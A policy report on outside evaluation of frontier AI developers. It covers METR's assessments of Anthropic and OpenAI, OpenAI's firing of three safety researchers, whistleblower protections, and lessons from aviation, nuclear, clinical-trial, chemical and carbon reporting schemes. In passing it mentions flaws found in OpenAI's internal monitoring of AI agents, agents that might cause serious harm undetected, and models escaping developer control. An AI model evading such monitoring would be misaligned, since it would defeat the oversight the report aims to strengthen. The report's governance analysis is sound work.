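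On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's findings may have sped up the decision, but Anthropic could have reached it without them.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

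Six weeks before the Anthropic assessment came out, Cotra wrote an essay about the problem it would run into. She works at METR but wrote in her own name. She argued that when evaluators examine a company from the inside and report only a general verdict, nobody else can tell whether they did a good job, so a company could choose friendly evaluators without anyone noticing. Requiring evaluators to publish their methods and evidence would let other scientists work out which of them are competent and willing to ask hard questions.

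Cotra calls this "evidence transparency". Outsiders would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying about what it had seen, but they could read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on METR's judgement. She thinks this matters especially for the risk of losing control of AI, since researchers have no settled way to measure it.

She also argues that it matters who takes part in the discussion. Scientists outside the companies would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they stand to gain much less than employees from faster progress. She expects that if these scientists had the evidence, the industry would settle on standards that balance safety and speed differently. A private exchange between companies would leave them out, even if it worked well.

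METR's two big reports from the second half of 2026 show where her standard is easy to meet and where it isn't. She thinks anyone who reads the Hugging Face report carefully can interpret it about as well as she can, although the team did not publish its code or the prompts it used to analyse the records. Nobody could say that of the Anthropic assessment. The difference probably comes from the subject more than the evaluators, because a company loses less by revealing what its agents wrote to each other than by revealing how it does research.

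A strict demand for public evidence could also leave evaluators with less information. If METR had refused to accept redactions, Anthropic might have shown it only what could be published, and METR would have known little more than the public. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to negotiate over intellectual property and that perfect transparency is impossible. But some compromises would do a company little harm. Anthropic could release the redacted figures after a year or two, when they would no longer help a competitor much, and other researchers could then check whether METR had judged them well. That would be too late for decisions about the models in question, but it would show how far to trust METR's later assessments.

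### The terms since October 2026

METR set out its current approach on 14 October 2026. Under this approach, METR may disclose that a company has used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. In the spring, METR had mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant. On 15 October, Anthropic announced METR's new employee-like access.

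| Assessment | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | OpenAI reviewed the report first |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions | Anthropic decided what its own report left out |
| Four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public facts | Companies approved facts about themselves and could leave silently, but could not veto the joint report |
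| Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Research data and staff, but not the unreleased models themselves | Anthropic could redact, and METR could say that it had |
| Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal systems, with access similar to an employee's | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can require some redactions |

METR has gained access and editorial freedom at nearly every step, but its reports have not become steadily easier to check. In the spring it could state that, with a few exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In November, after seeing much more, it had to say that most of its best evidence was missing from the report. The November report is still better for readers than one based on less evidence, provided they trust METR.

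The November assessment was nearly finished when the new access began, so it offers little evidence of how the arrangement will work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have desks and company equipment at Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that access isn't enough and that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluating its models, but her point applies to the November assessment, which nobody can repeat without the missing data. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. If two evaluators studied the same question separately, readers could partly check each one's findings against the other's.

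Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it. METR meets the financial part of this standard fairly well, since it takes no fees. It is harder to call METR independent in practice, because it can't do this work unless a company gives it access. The White House Accord should help a little, because it is harder for a company to go without an outside evaluator once it has promised to have one, but the company can still choose someone other than METR.

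METR has also published proposals, open to any developer, to study a company's internal incidents, whether training might be hiding signs of worse behaviour, whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up research. So far METR lists only one company-wide assessment since the four-company pilot, at Anthropic. The public therefore has an independent estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but not at OpenAI, Google or Meta. The consequences for Anthropic included headlines about its redactions and a call for a subpoena, while its rivals, which had published no comparable assessment, attracted much less attention.

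## Employees as a source: dismissals, protections and outside contacts

METR relied on people as well as records in its investigations. It interviewed staff at Anthropic and worked with a technical contact inside OpenAI. Outsiders can request a log only if they know it exists, and the engineers who keep the log also know about any gaps in it.

Employees can also contradict their company's official answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that after METR found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, OpenAI told METR it had patched those affecting the system in use, but METR hadn't evaluated that claim. The engineers responsible for the patches would know whether it was true.

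Employees may have good reasons not to disclose safety problems. Many own shares in the company, so bad news costs them money, and they can lose their jobs for revealing too much. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 made the risk of losing one's job much more visible.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also been involved in the investigation and was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that humans can still follow the models' reasoning. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

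The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Its sources said OpenAI had fired the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

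A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it, they say they don't believe their dealings with outsiders ever went beyond the mandates of their jobs. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time. They say Balesni kept his managers informed, discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They don't say that Korbak removed such details from what he told METR.

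Wang's case differs because OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, that IT failed to do so, and that she told the executive within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident. All three deny giving The Information the material for its article about a new OpenAI model design that might be harder to monitor, and say the article undermined their own work.

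OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. A spokesperson also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies the three had broken or how it protects employees who raise concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

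More details came out on 22 October. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by EconoTimes, OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had investigated the break-in with METR. OpenAI considered Signal, an encrypted messaging app, unapproved, but said its use was not the only reason for the firings. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Nothing public connects the researchers with that case, but it may explain why the company was so worried about leaks.

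| Subject | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | Evidence not made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with evaluators | They broke clear policies, and the misconduct went further than this | It was part of their jobs, and the policies were still changing | The policies and the messages |
| Balesni's documents | No specific public answer | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | The documents and any approvals |
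| Wang's email access | No specific public answer | She asked IT to end it and reported her mistake at once | The IT request and her message to the executive |
| Signal chats | Unapproved, but not the only reason | Not mentioned in their letter | What the chats said |
| Motive | Not retaliation | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests | The findings of OpenAI's investigation |

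Neither side has published much evidence. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to *Fortune*. METR doesn't seem to have commented publicly, and its own rules would limit what its staff could say about confidential dealings with a developer.

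Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have followed his team's usual practice while breaking a written rule that nobody had enforced. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the rules that applied in August and September, with their dates. Publishing a rule about approved messaging apps would reveal nothing about a model. OpenAI could also confirm or deny that Wang had asked IT to remove her access. The disappearing messages are a harder problem, because the best evidence for either side may have been lost with them.

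The evidence of retaliation is weak. Bot Mutiny notes that all three researchers had posted in September in favour of slowing AI development or about safety concerns. But Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development, so support for a slowdown alone is unlikely to explain the firings. It is more plausible that OpenAI objected to how closely the three worked with outsiders. Its motive could have been an ordinary security concern, a wish to control what evaluators learn, or both.

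Even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, the way it handled the dismissals may discourage staff from talking to evaluators. Employees know that OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact soon after the investigation, but not what he did wrong. A cautious engineer might now answer only the questions METR asks, without volunteering more important information that METR didn't think to ask about. Nobody has measured how common this is, and METR would have trouble noticing it.

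The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its September promise to host embedded evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. In late October, it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors but gave no date.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before, dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports. Aschenbrenner later gave his side in an interview, which Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*. He had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign, and had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security. He said the alleged leak was a document about future safety measures that he had sent to three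 outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive material. Balesni's defence two and a half years later was very similar. OpenAI evidently had still not made its rules clear enough to prevent another such dispute.

A larger dispute began in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling very powerful AI, resigned. *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary from that month, treats their resignations as part of a wider pattern of departures among the company's safety staff. Few of those who left had publicly explained why. The journalist Kelsey Piper then reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked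 on forecasting and governance, refused to sign even though the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. Within days, OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the ban on criticism and that they would keep their equity.

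These agreements could have silenced people without OpenAI ever enforcing them. A former employee who saw a false statement in a system card would have had to risk losing a large sum of money to correct it. Because the agreements were secret, readers could not know that some of the best-informed critics had agreed not to criticize the company. Anthropic had also banned criticism in some severance agreements. It acknowledged this in July 2024, and that October it promised in its safety framework not to use such clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns.

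In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints it. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not use agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding earned pay or equity.
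- They would set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns about risk with those same bodies and with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

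The independent organisation in the second principle would be a trusted intermediary. The fourth principle is the most contentious, because it lets an employee decide that the other channels have failed. A company could reasonably fear that someone who lost an internal argument would publish its secrets. But the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed, so a company could reduce this risk by creating one.

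Companies have moved furthest on the first principle. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that it was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. The institute noted that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed its exit agreements. No frontier developer is known to have accepted the fourth principle.

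A published whistleblowing policy lets outsiders check who receives reports and whether former employees and contractors can use the channel. But it wouldn't have settled the 2026 dispute, because it covers people who report concerns, and Korbak and Balesni say they were doing their ordinary work with outside experts.

### What the law protects

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report that someone has broken a law. Federal law protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders, and people who report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC also forbids companies from obstructing such reports, and in 2024 whistleblowers complained to it that OpenAI's agreements did so. An AI engineer can use these laws if the company has misled its investors about a danger, but not simply because the danger exists.

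California's general whistleblower law similarly protects employees only when they tell the government or a manager about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. The signatories of the 2024 letter made this limit their main complaint about existing protections, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly closes this gap. It protects staff at frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of the act. They can also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain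 kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, for legitimate reasons.

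The protection still has large gaps. A salesperson or an ordinary programmer who comes across a danger may not qualify. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but it doesn't list independent evaluators or journalists. An OpenAI researcher who told METR about a danger would therefore probably have less protection than one who told the attorney general, even though METR might understand the danger better. A federal trade secrets law similarly protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not people who disclose it to a nonprofit.

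Suppose an engineer discovers that colleagues approve an AI model's code without reading it. This alone is unlikely to count as a catastrophic danger. But if the company's published safety framework promises human review, the engineer can report a violation, because the California act requires the largest developers to follow their own frameworks. If the framework says only that the company "may" review code, the engineer probably has nothing illegal to report. Vague promises therefore leave the employees who know whether the company keeps them with less protection.

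The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no one had broken a law. But it would protect outside reports only to public authorities, so it wouldn't by itself make it safe for employees to talk to a private evaluator.

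### Rules for a reporting body

A voluntary body can't give employees the legal protection they lack, but it can ask companies to provide some of it by contract. A company could promise its staff in writing to treat a good-faith report to the body like a report to its own board. Employees would have a better chance of enforcing that promise in court than a statement on the company's website.

**Named or anonymous reports.** An anonymous report protects its author, but the body receiving it can't easily judge how much the author knows or ask follow-up questions. In a team of five, the content alone may still reveal who wrote it. A better default is for the body to know the person's name and keep it from the company. People who won't accept that should have an anonymous mailbox through which the body can reply.

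The body could also ask everyone sensitive questions, so that answering doesn't single anybody out. For example, it could ask 200 engineers whether they have ever approved code without reading it. Each engineer tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" on heads whatever the truth is, and answers honestly on tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If 130 say yes, about 100 probably did so because their coin came up heads. The other 30 come from the roughly 100 who answered honestly, so about 30% of the engineers have done it, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The method is too imprecise for small teams and can't collect details, but it could show whether an official answer is badly wrong.

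**Authorised contacts.** Every assessment needs employees whose job is to talk to the evaluators. The company should name them in writing and say what their role covers. But if evaluators can speak only to these people, the company controls what they hear, so evaluators should also be able to interview other employees of their choice without managers in the room.

**Written rules on what staff may say** should exist before the work starts, and changes should apply only to later conduct. The rules could let staff contacts discuss some subjects freely, such as which tests the company ran, which safeguards failed and whether they disagree with the company's draft. Contacts would need approval to discuss others, such as a model's design or the company's computing power, and could never share passwords or model weights. Someone should be on call to decide doubtful cases within a day, since an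 investigation like the one at OpenAI can last less than a week.

The rules should also specify a channel that keeps a record. If OpenAI and the evaluators had agreed on one and the researchers had used it, an independent person could now check whether their messages contained secrets. Employees might speak less freely on a channel their employer can read, so the evaluators should hold the records of confidential interviews.

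**Protection for the company.** Employees can be wrong, see only part of a system, or bear a grudge. The body should ask them to separate what they saw from what they heard, and check a serious claim against records or with a second person before relying on it. It should also let the company respond before publication. Someone who knowingly lies should lose protection, but no one should lose their job over an honest mistake. Otherwise employees would delay warnings until they were certain.

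**Dismissals.** Companies must be able to fire a contact who gives away secrets. But if a company dismisses or reassigns a contact during an assessment or within a year of it, the body should learn of this and be free to publish it. An independent reviewer could then examine the evidence in confidence and decide whether the rule the company cites existed when the employee acted, and whether the employee broke it. The secrets would stay private, and the remaining staff would know what they could safely say.

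## Voluntary reporting in other industries

Pilots used to worry that admitting a mistake could end their careers, much as AI engineers worry about speaking to outside evaluators. American aviation dealt with this in 1976 by sending reports to a body that couldn't punish anyone. Nuclear power, medical research, the chemical industry and electricity companies have tried other ways to obtain safety or environmental information, and researchers have measured some of the results.

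### Aviation: a recipient that cannot punish

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

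The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme the following spring. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* says the FAA recognised that people wouldn't trust a programme run by the agency that enforces the rules, so it asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has worked this way since April 1976, with the FAA helping to pay for it.

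The reporter's name appears only on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts screen each report within five working days, and that an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved and returns the strip, stamped with the date. It keeps no copy of the strip unless the report describes an accident or a crime, so the reporter holds the only proof of filing. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

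A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can use the stamped strip to avoid a fine or a suspended certificate, though the FAA may still record a violation. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA also can't use the report as evidence, though it can act if it learns of the same event from another source. Pilots value this leniency because the FAA has the power to ground them, and NASA couldn't have offered it without the FAA.

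The number of reports grew from about 400 a month early on to 8,841 a month in 2023, and the total has passed 2.3 million. When a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert to whoever is able to fix it, but it has no authority to make them act. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could miss in bad weather. Between 2014 and 2023, NASA sent roughly one alert for every 600 reports.

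NASA credits the system with contributing to several important changes, including a 1981 rule against distracting the crew at critical stages of a flight. But it concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

The reports are much better at showing that a hazard exists than how common it is. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify them, and FAA's *Business Rules* says that less than 20% of them enter the searchable database. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* adds that people often treat the data as statistically valid when it isn't. Reports fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, most likely because the pandemic reduced air traffic. The waiver probably distorts the counts too, since pilots have the most reason to report when they think they have broken a rule.

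People also don't report what they no longer notice. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators examined how helicopter crews responded to warnings about nearby aircraft. Crews were supposed to spot the other aircraft before taking responsibility for avoiding it. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) cites an Army instructor who sometimes answered before he had seen the aircraft, if he knew it was far away. Someone who considers that normal has little reason to report it. Engineers who have got used to approving an AI model's code without reading it could fail to report that practice for the same reason.

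Automatic records can fill this gap, but only if somebody acts on them. The FAA's flight data showed 4,067 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of an aeroplane, including 348 when they came within 500 feet. A helicopter flying at the maximum recommended height over the river's eastern shore could pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane landing on one of the runways. The FAA couldn't produce records of the annual route reviews that its rules required.

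NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the FAA also failed to act on warnings from local controllers and helicopter operators, and that the Army took only a limited part in safety reporting systems. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* describes testimony that managers in the FAA's air traffic organisation "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". The collision is strong evidence that collecting warnings, even thousands of them, achieves little if nobody has to respond, though it doesn't test ASRS itself because the investigators' counts came from automatic data.

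### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

American nuclear companies inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards. The companies also had a strong motive of their own, because electricity can come from other sources and one bad accident could lead the public to demand the closure of every reactor. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes an executive who told his fellow chief executives that each company was "a hostage of every other licensee".

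The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. Its teams visit each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review by 18 to 25 experts and a visit by a smaller group. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, rate the station from 1 to 5, and give the results to the company's chief executive in person. Between visits, INPO staff monitor data from every plant for signs of decline.

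Many of the inspectors work for other nuclear companies. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, and employees on loan for 18 to 24 months make up about a third of its technical staff. They know where problems are likely to be hidden at a plant because they run similar plants. They also take what they learn back to their employers, which the industry considers one of the main benefits.

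The ratings are confidential. Members may not share reports with outsiders or use them for competitive advantage, and are supposed to keep them out of lawsuits. INPO told congressional auditors that publication would make companies defensive and might lead them to aim only for the legal minimum. In 1990, a federal court accepted that the NRC could withhold one class of INPO reports from the public, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

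INPO can put pressure on companies while keeping its evaluations secret from the public. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the company's chief executive, then with its board, and as a last step INPO can suspend the company's membership. Poor evaluations can also raise a company's insurance costs, because members have told INPO to share them with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers damage to the plants and the cost of replacing their electricity. In 1991, liability insurers didn't get the evaluations, so the ratings affected the price of insuring companies against their own losses more directly than the price of insuring them against harm to the public.

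The regulator, the NRC, adds to the pressure. INPO first asks a company to report any violation of federal rules itself. If the company doesn't, INPO has to make sure that the NRC finds out. In 1991, NRC inspectors could also read INPO's evaluations at the plants, though they weren't supposed to take copies or base regulatory action on them. Under these rules, a member company couldn't use confidentiality to hide a violation from the government.

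American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. Taylor and Wolak found that the fleet produced less than half of its maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. INPO puts the median at above 93% at the end of 2024. Reliability is only an indirect measure of safety, but the two are related. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) explain in *Learning by Accident?* that most unplanned outages start with an emergency shutdown, which strains equipment and makes a serious accident more likely.

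Researchers can't easily tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every company joined and left no non-members for comparison. The NRC had also changed its oversight, and operators were gaining experience. The profit motive may also have helped. About half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent producers, and *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after these sales. INPO can't explain that difference, since the reactors were under its system before and after.

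An INPO executive says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Many of the precautions INPO recommends therefore save nuclear companies money. AI developers can't expect every precaution to save them money. For example, having a person read every change to the training code slows research and may never pay for itself.

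INPO's confidential channel also reduced what the public learned from the regulator. At the end of the 1980s, the NRC issued about 90 public notices a year on potential safety problems. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry. One case concerned a type of relief valve that had caused problems at three plants, and the public had no notice that the problem might affect others. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had sent a similar warning.

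The NRC had also cut one kind of inspection in the early 1980s, from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still relying on INPO instead of doing its own inspections. More recently, Camacho reports, the NRC's chair has justified plans to reduce inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He considers INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

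But several new reactor companies are reluctant to join. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to a framework developed for larger reactors because it did not yet know how the government would oversee small ones. Others said they might join, and most are still years from producing electricity. If they stay out while the government cuts its inspections, they could receive less scrutiny than companies with more experience.

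### Medical trials: journals that refuse

For many years, a drug company could run several trials and publish only those that made its drug look good. Doctors couldn't tell whether an unfavourable trial existed. In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would not publish trials that weren't in a public register. Researchers had to register new trials before enrolling patients, and had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way.

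*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that entries in the main American register rose by 73% around the deadline, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October. This is some of the clearest evidence in any industry that private pressure can produce disclosure, because the increase was so sudden and coincided with the deadline. Researchers also gave up little by registering, since a company disclosed the existence and purpose of a trial but not its results.

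The entries also improved, though by less. The share of company trials that stated a primary outcome, the main result to be measured, rose from 66% to 76%. Many of the stated outcomes were still vague, so researchers could later choose the most favorable measure.

The journals didn't check very carefully. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 published trials and found that fewer than half were adequately registered. Among the 147 that were, the published outcome differed from the registered one in 31%. An editor could have found many of these problems by comparing the paper with the register.

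Congress made registration compulsory for many trials in 2007 and required their sponsors to report results, usually within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that 41% of 4,209 trials met the deadline and 64% had reported at any point. The government could impose large daily fines but had not yet done so. The comparison with 2005 isn't quite fair, since results are more sensitive and take more work to report than a trial's existence. But a journal's refusal to publish was also a more immediate and likely penalty than a fine.

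### Chemicals: membership without sanctions

American chemical makers launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required its members to adopt codes on pollution, accident prevention and communication with the public. Members assessed their own progress. The association could expel companies that fell short, but it did not.

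King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants must report their emissions by law. Members tended to be dirtier than non-members already, and they improved more slowly after the programme started. King and Lenox suspected that weak performers joined partly to benefit from the other members' reputation, and that the programme could not force them to improve.

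*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) came to a similar conclusion about pollution. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. But a companion study by the same researchers found that members had about 69% fewer accidents than they would have had otherwise. The companies' own interests could explain the difference, because an explosion destroys a company's equipment and draws attention to the whole industry, while neighbours may never notice a gradual release of chemicals.

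The association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s. Auditors check a company's management system, meaning its procedures for setting goals, assigning responsibility and correcting faults. The studies above use data from before this change, so they can't show whether it helped. Certification means that a company can no longer vouch for itself alone, but a company with excellent procedures can still pollute heavily.

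In 1984, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined management controls at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and did not foresee the extensive equipment failures that followed. According to GAO, the NRC then replaced these inspections with ones that examined a single safety system in depth, from design to testing. Inspectors looked into management controls if they found a fault. The auditors that AI developers have promised to hire could work the same way, by testing one safeguard thoroughly before they read the company's policies.

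### Carbon: reports that nobody checked

The accuracy of voluntary reports is easier to check in corporate carbon disclosure than in cybersecurity sharing centres, whose exchanges are mostly confidential. In the 1990s, the US Department of Energy opened a voluntary register where companies could report reductions in their greenhouse gas emissions. A company could report on the whole firm or only on projects it selected, and nobody had to verify the figures.

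*Strategic Environmental Disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) checked the reports of electricity companies on the register against estimates of their actual emissions, based on separate records. As a group, the participants reported reductions while their total emissions rose. Companies that stayed off the register reduced their emissions. Participation had no significant effect on how much carbon a company emitted per unit of electricity.

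A company that closed one old boiler and expanded elsewhere could truthfully report only the closure. The register did not require companies to report all their emissions, and nobody routinely compared the reports with existing records. Someone who read only the register would have concluded that its members were the ones making progress, when the opposite was true.

An AI developer could mislead in the same way by reporting ten faults it had fixed and leaving out a more serious one it hadn't.

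### Four features compared

The five cases differ in who could withhold something from the company or person involved, what protected those who reported, who checked the reports, and whether a regulator backed the scheme.

| Case | Who could refuse something | Protection for the reporter | Who checked | Regulator in the background | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | The FAA could deny leniency | Names removed; penalties waived | Nobody, as a rule | Strong | Over 2.3 million reports; effect on accidents unknown |
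| INPO | INPO, and an insurer setting prices | Confidential ratings | Experts from other companies | Strong | Much higher reliability; cause uncertain |
| Trial registration | Leading journals | None needed for most trials | Journals, but loosely | Weak at first | Registrations up 73% in five months |
| Responsible Care | The association, in theory | Self-assessment kept internal | Nobody until the mid-2000s | Strong on emissions reporting | Pollution no better than outsiders'; fewer accidents |
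| Carbon register | Nobody | Companies chose what to report | Nobody | Weak on carbon | Reported reductions while emissions rose |

The two programmes with the weakest results never refused members anything or checked what they did. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of the four features, and the outcomes aren't directly comparable. Still, the pattern fits what happened within each case. For example, researchers registered their trials when journals were about to refuse their papers, but many failed to report results when they weren't fined for it.

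Frontier AI has no good equivalent of the medical journals. Researchers needed those journals for their careers, and the editors acted together, so an author who refused to register a trial couldn't publish in another leading journal instead. AI developers can publish reports on their own websites. Large customers and insurers could withhold business or coverage from them, but so far they haven't done so together. An evaluator can decline to assess a company that imposes bad terms, but the company can then hire another evaluator. If the main evaluators all agreed to refuse the same terms, such as a company veto over the final report, their leverage would be much closer to that of the journals.

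The AI industry has confidential channels for sharing safety information, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and some legal protection for employees. But it has nothing like the aviation waiver, in which the authority that could punish a person promises not to. California could try a version of this waiver, since its attorney general enforces the state's AI law. A developer that promptly reported an unintended breach could avoid a fine if nobody had been hurt and it hadn't reported a similar breach in the past five years. The state would have to write the exclusions as tightly as the FAA did, or a company could use a quick report to excuse a deliberate violation.

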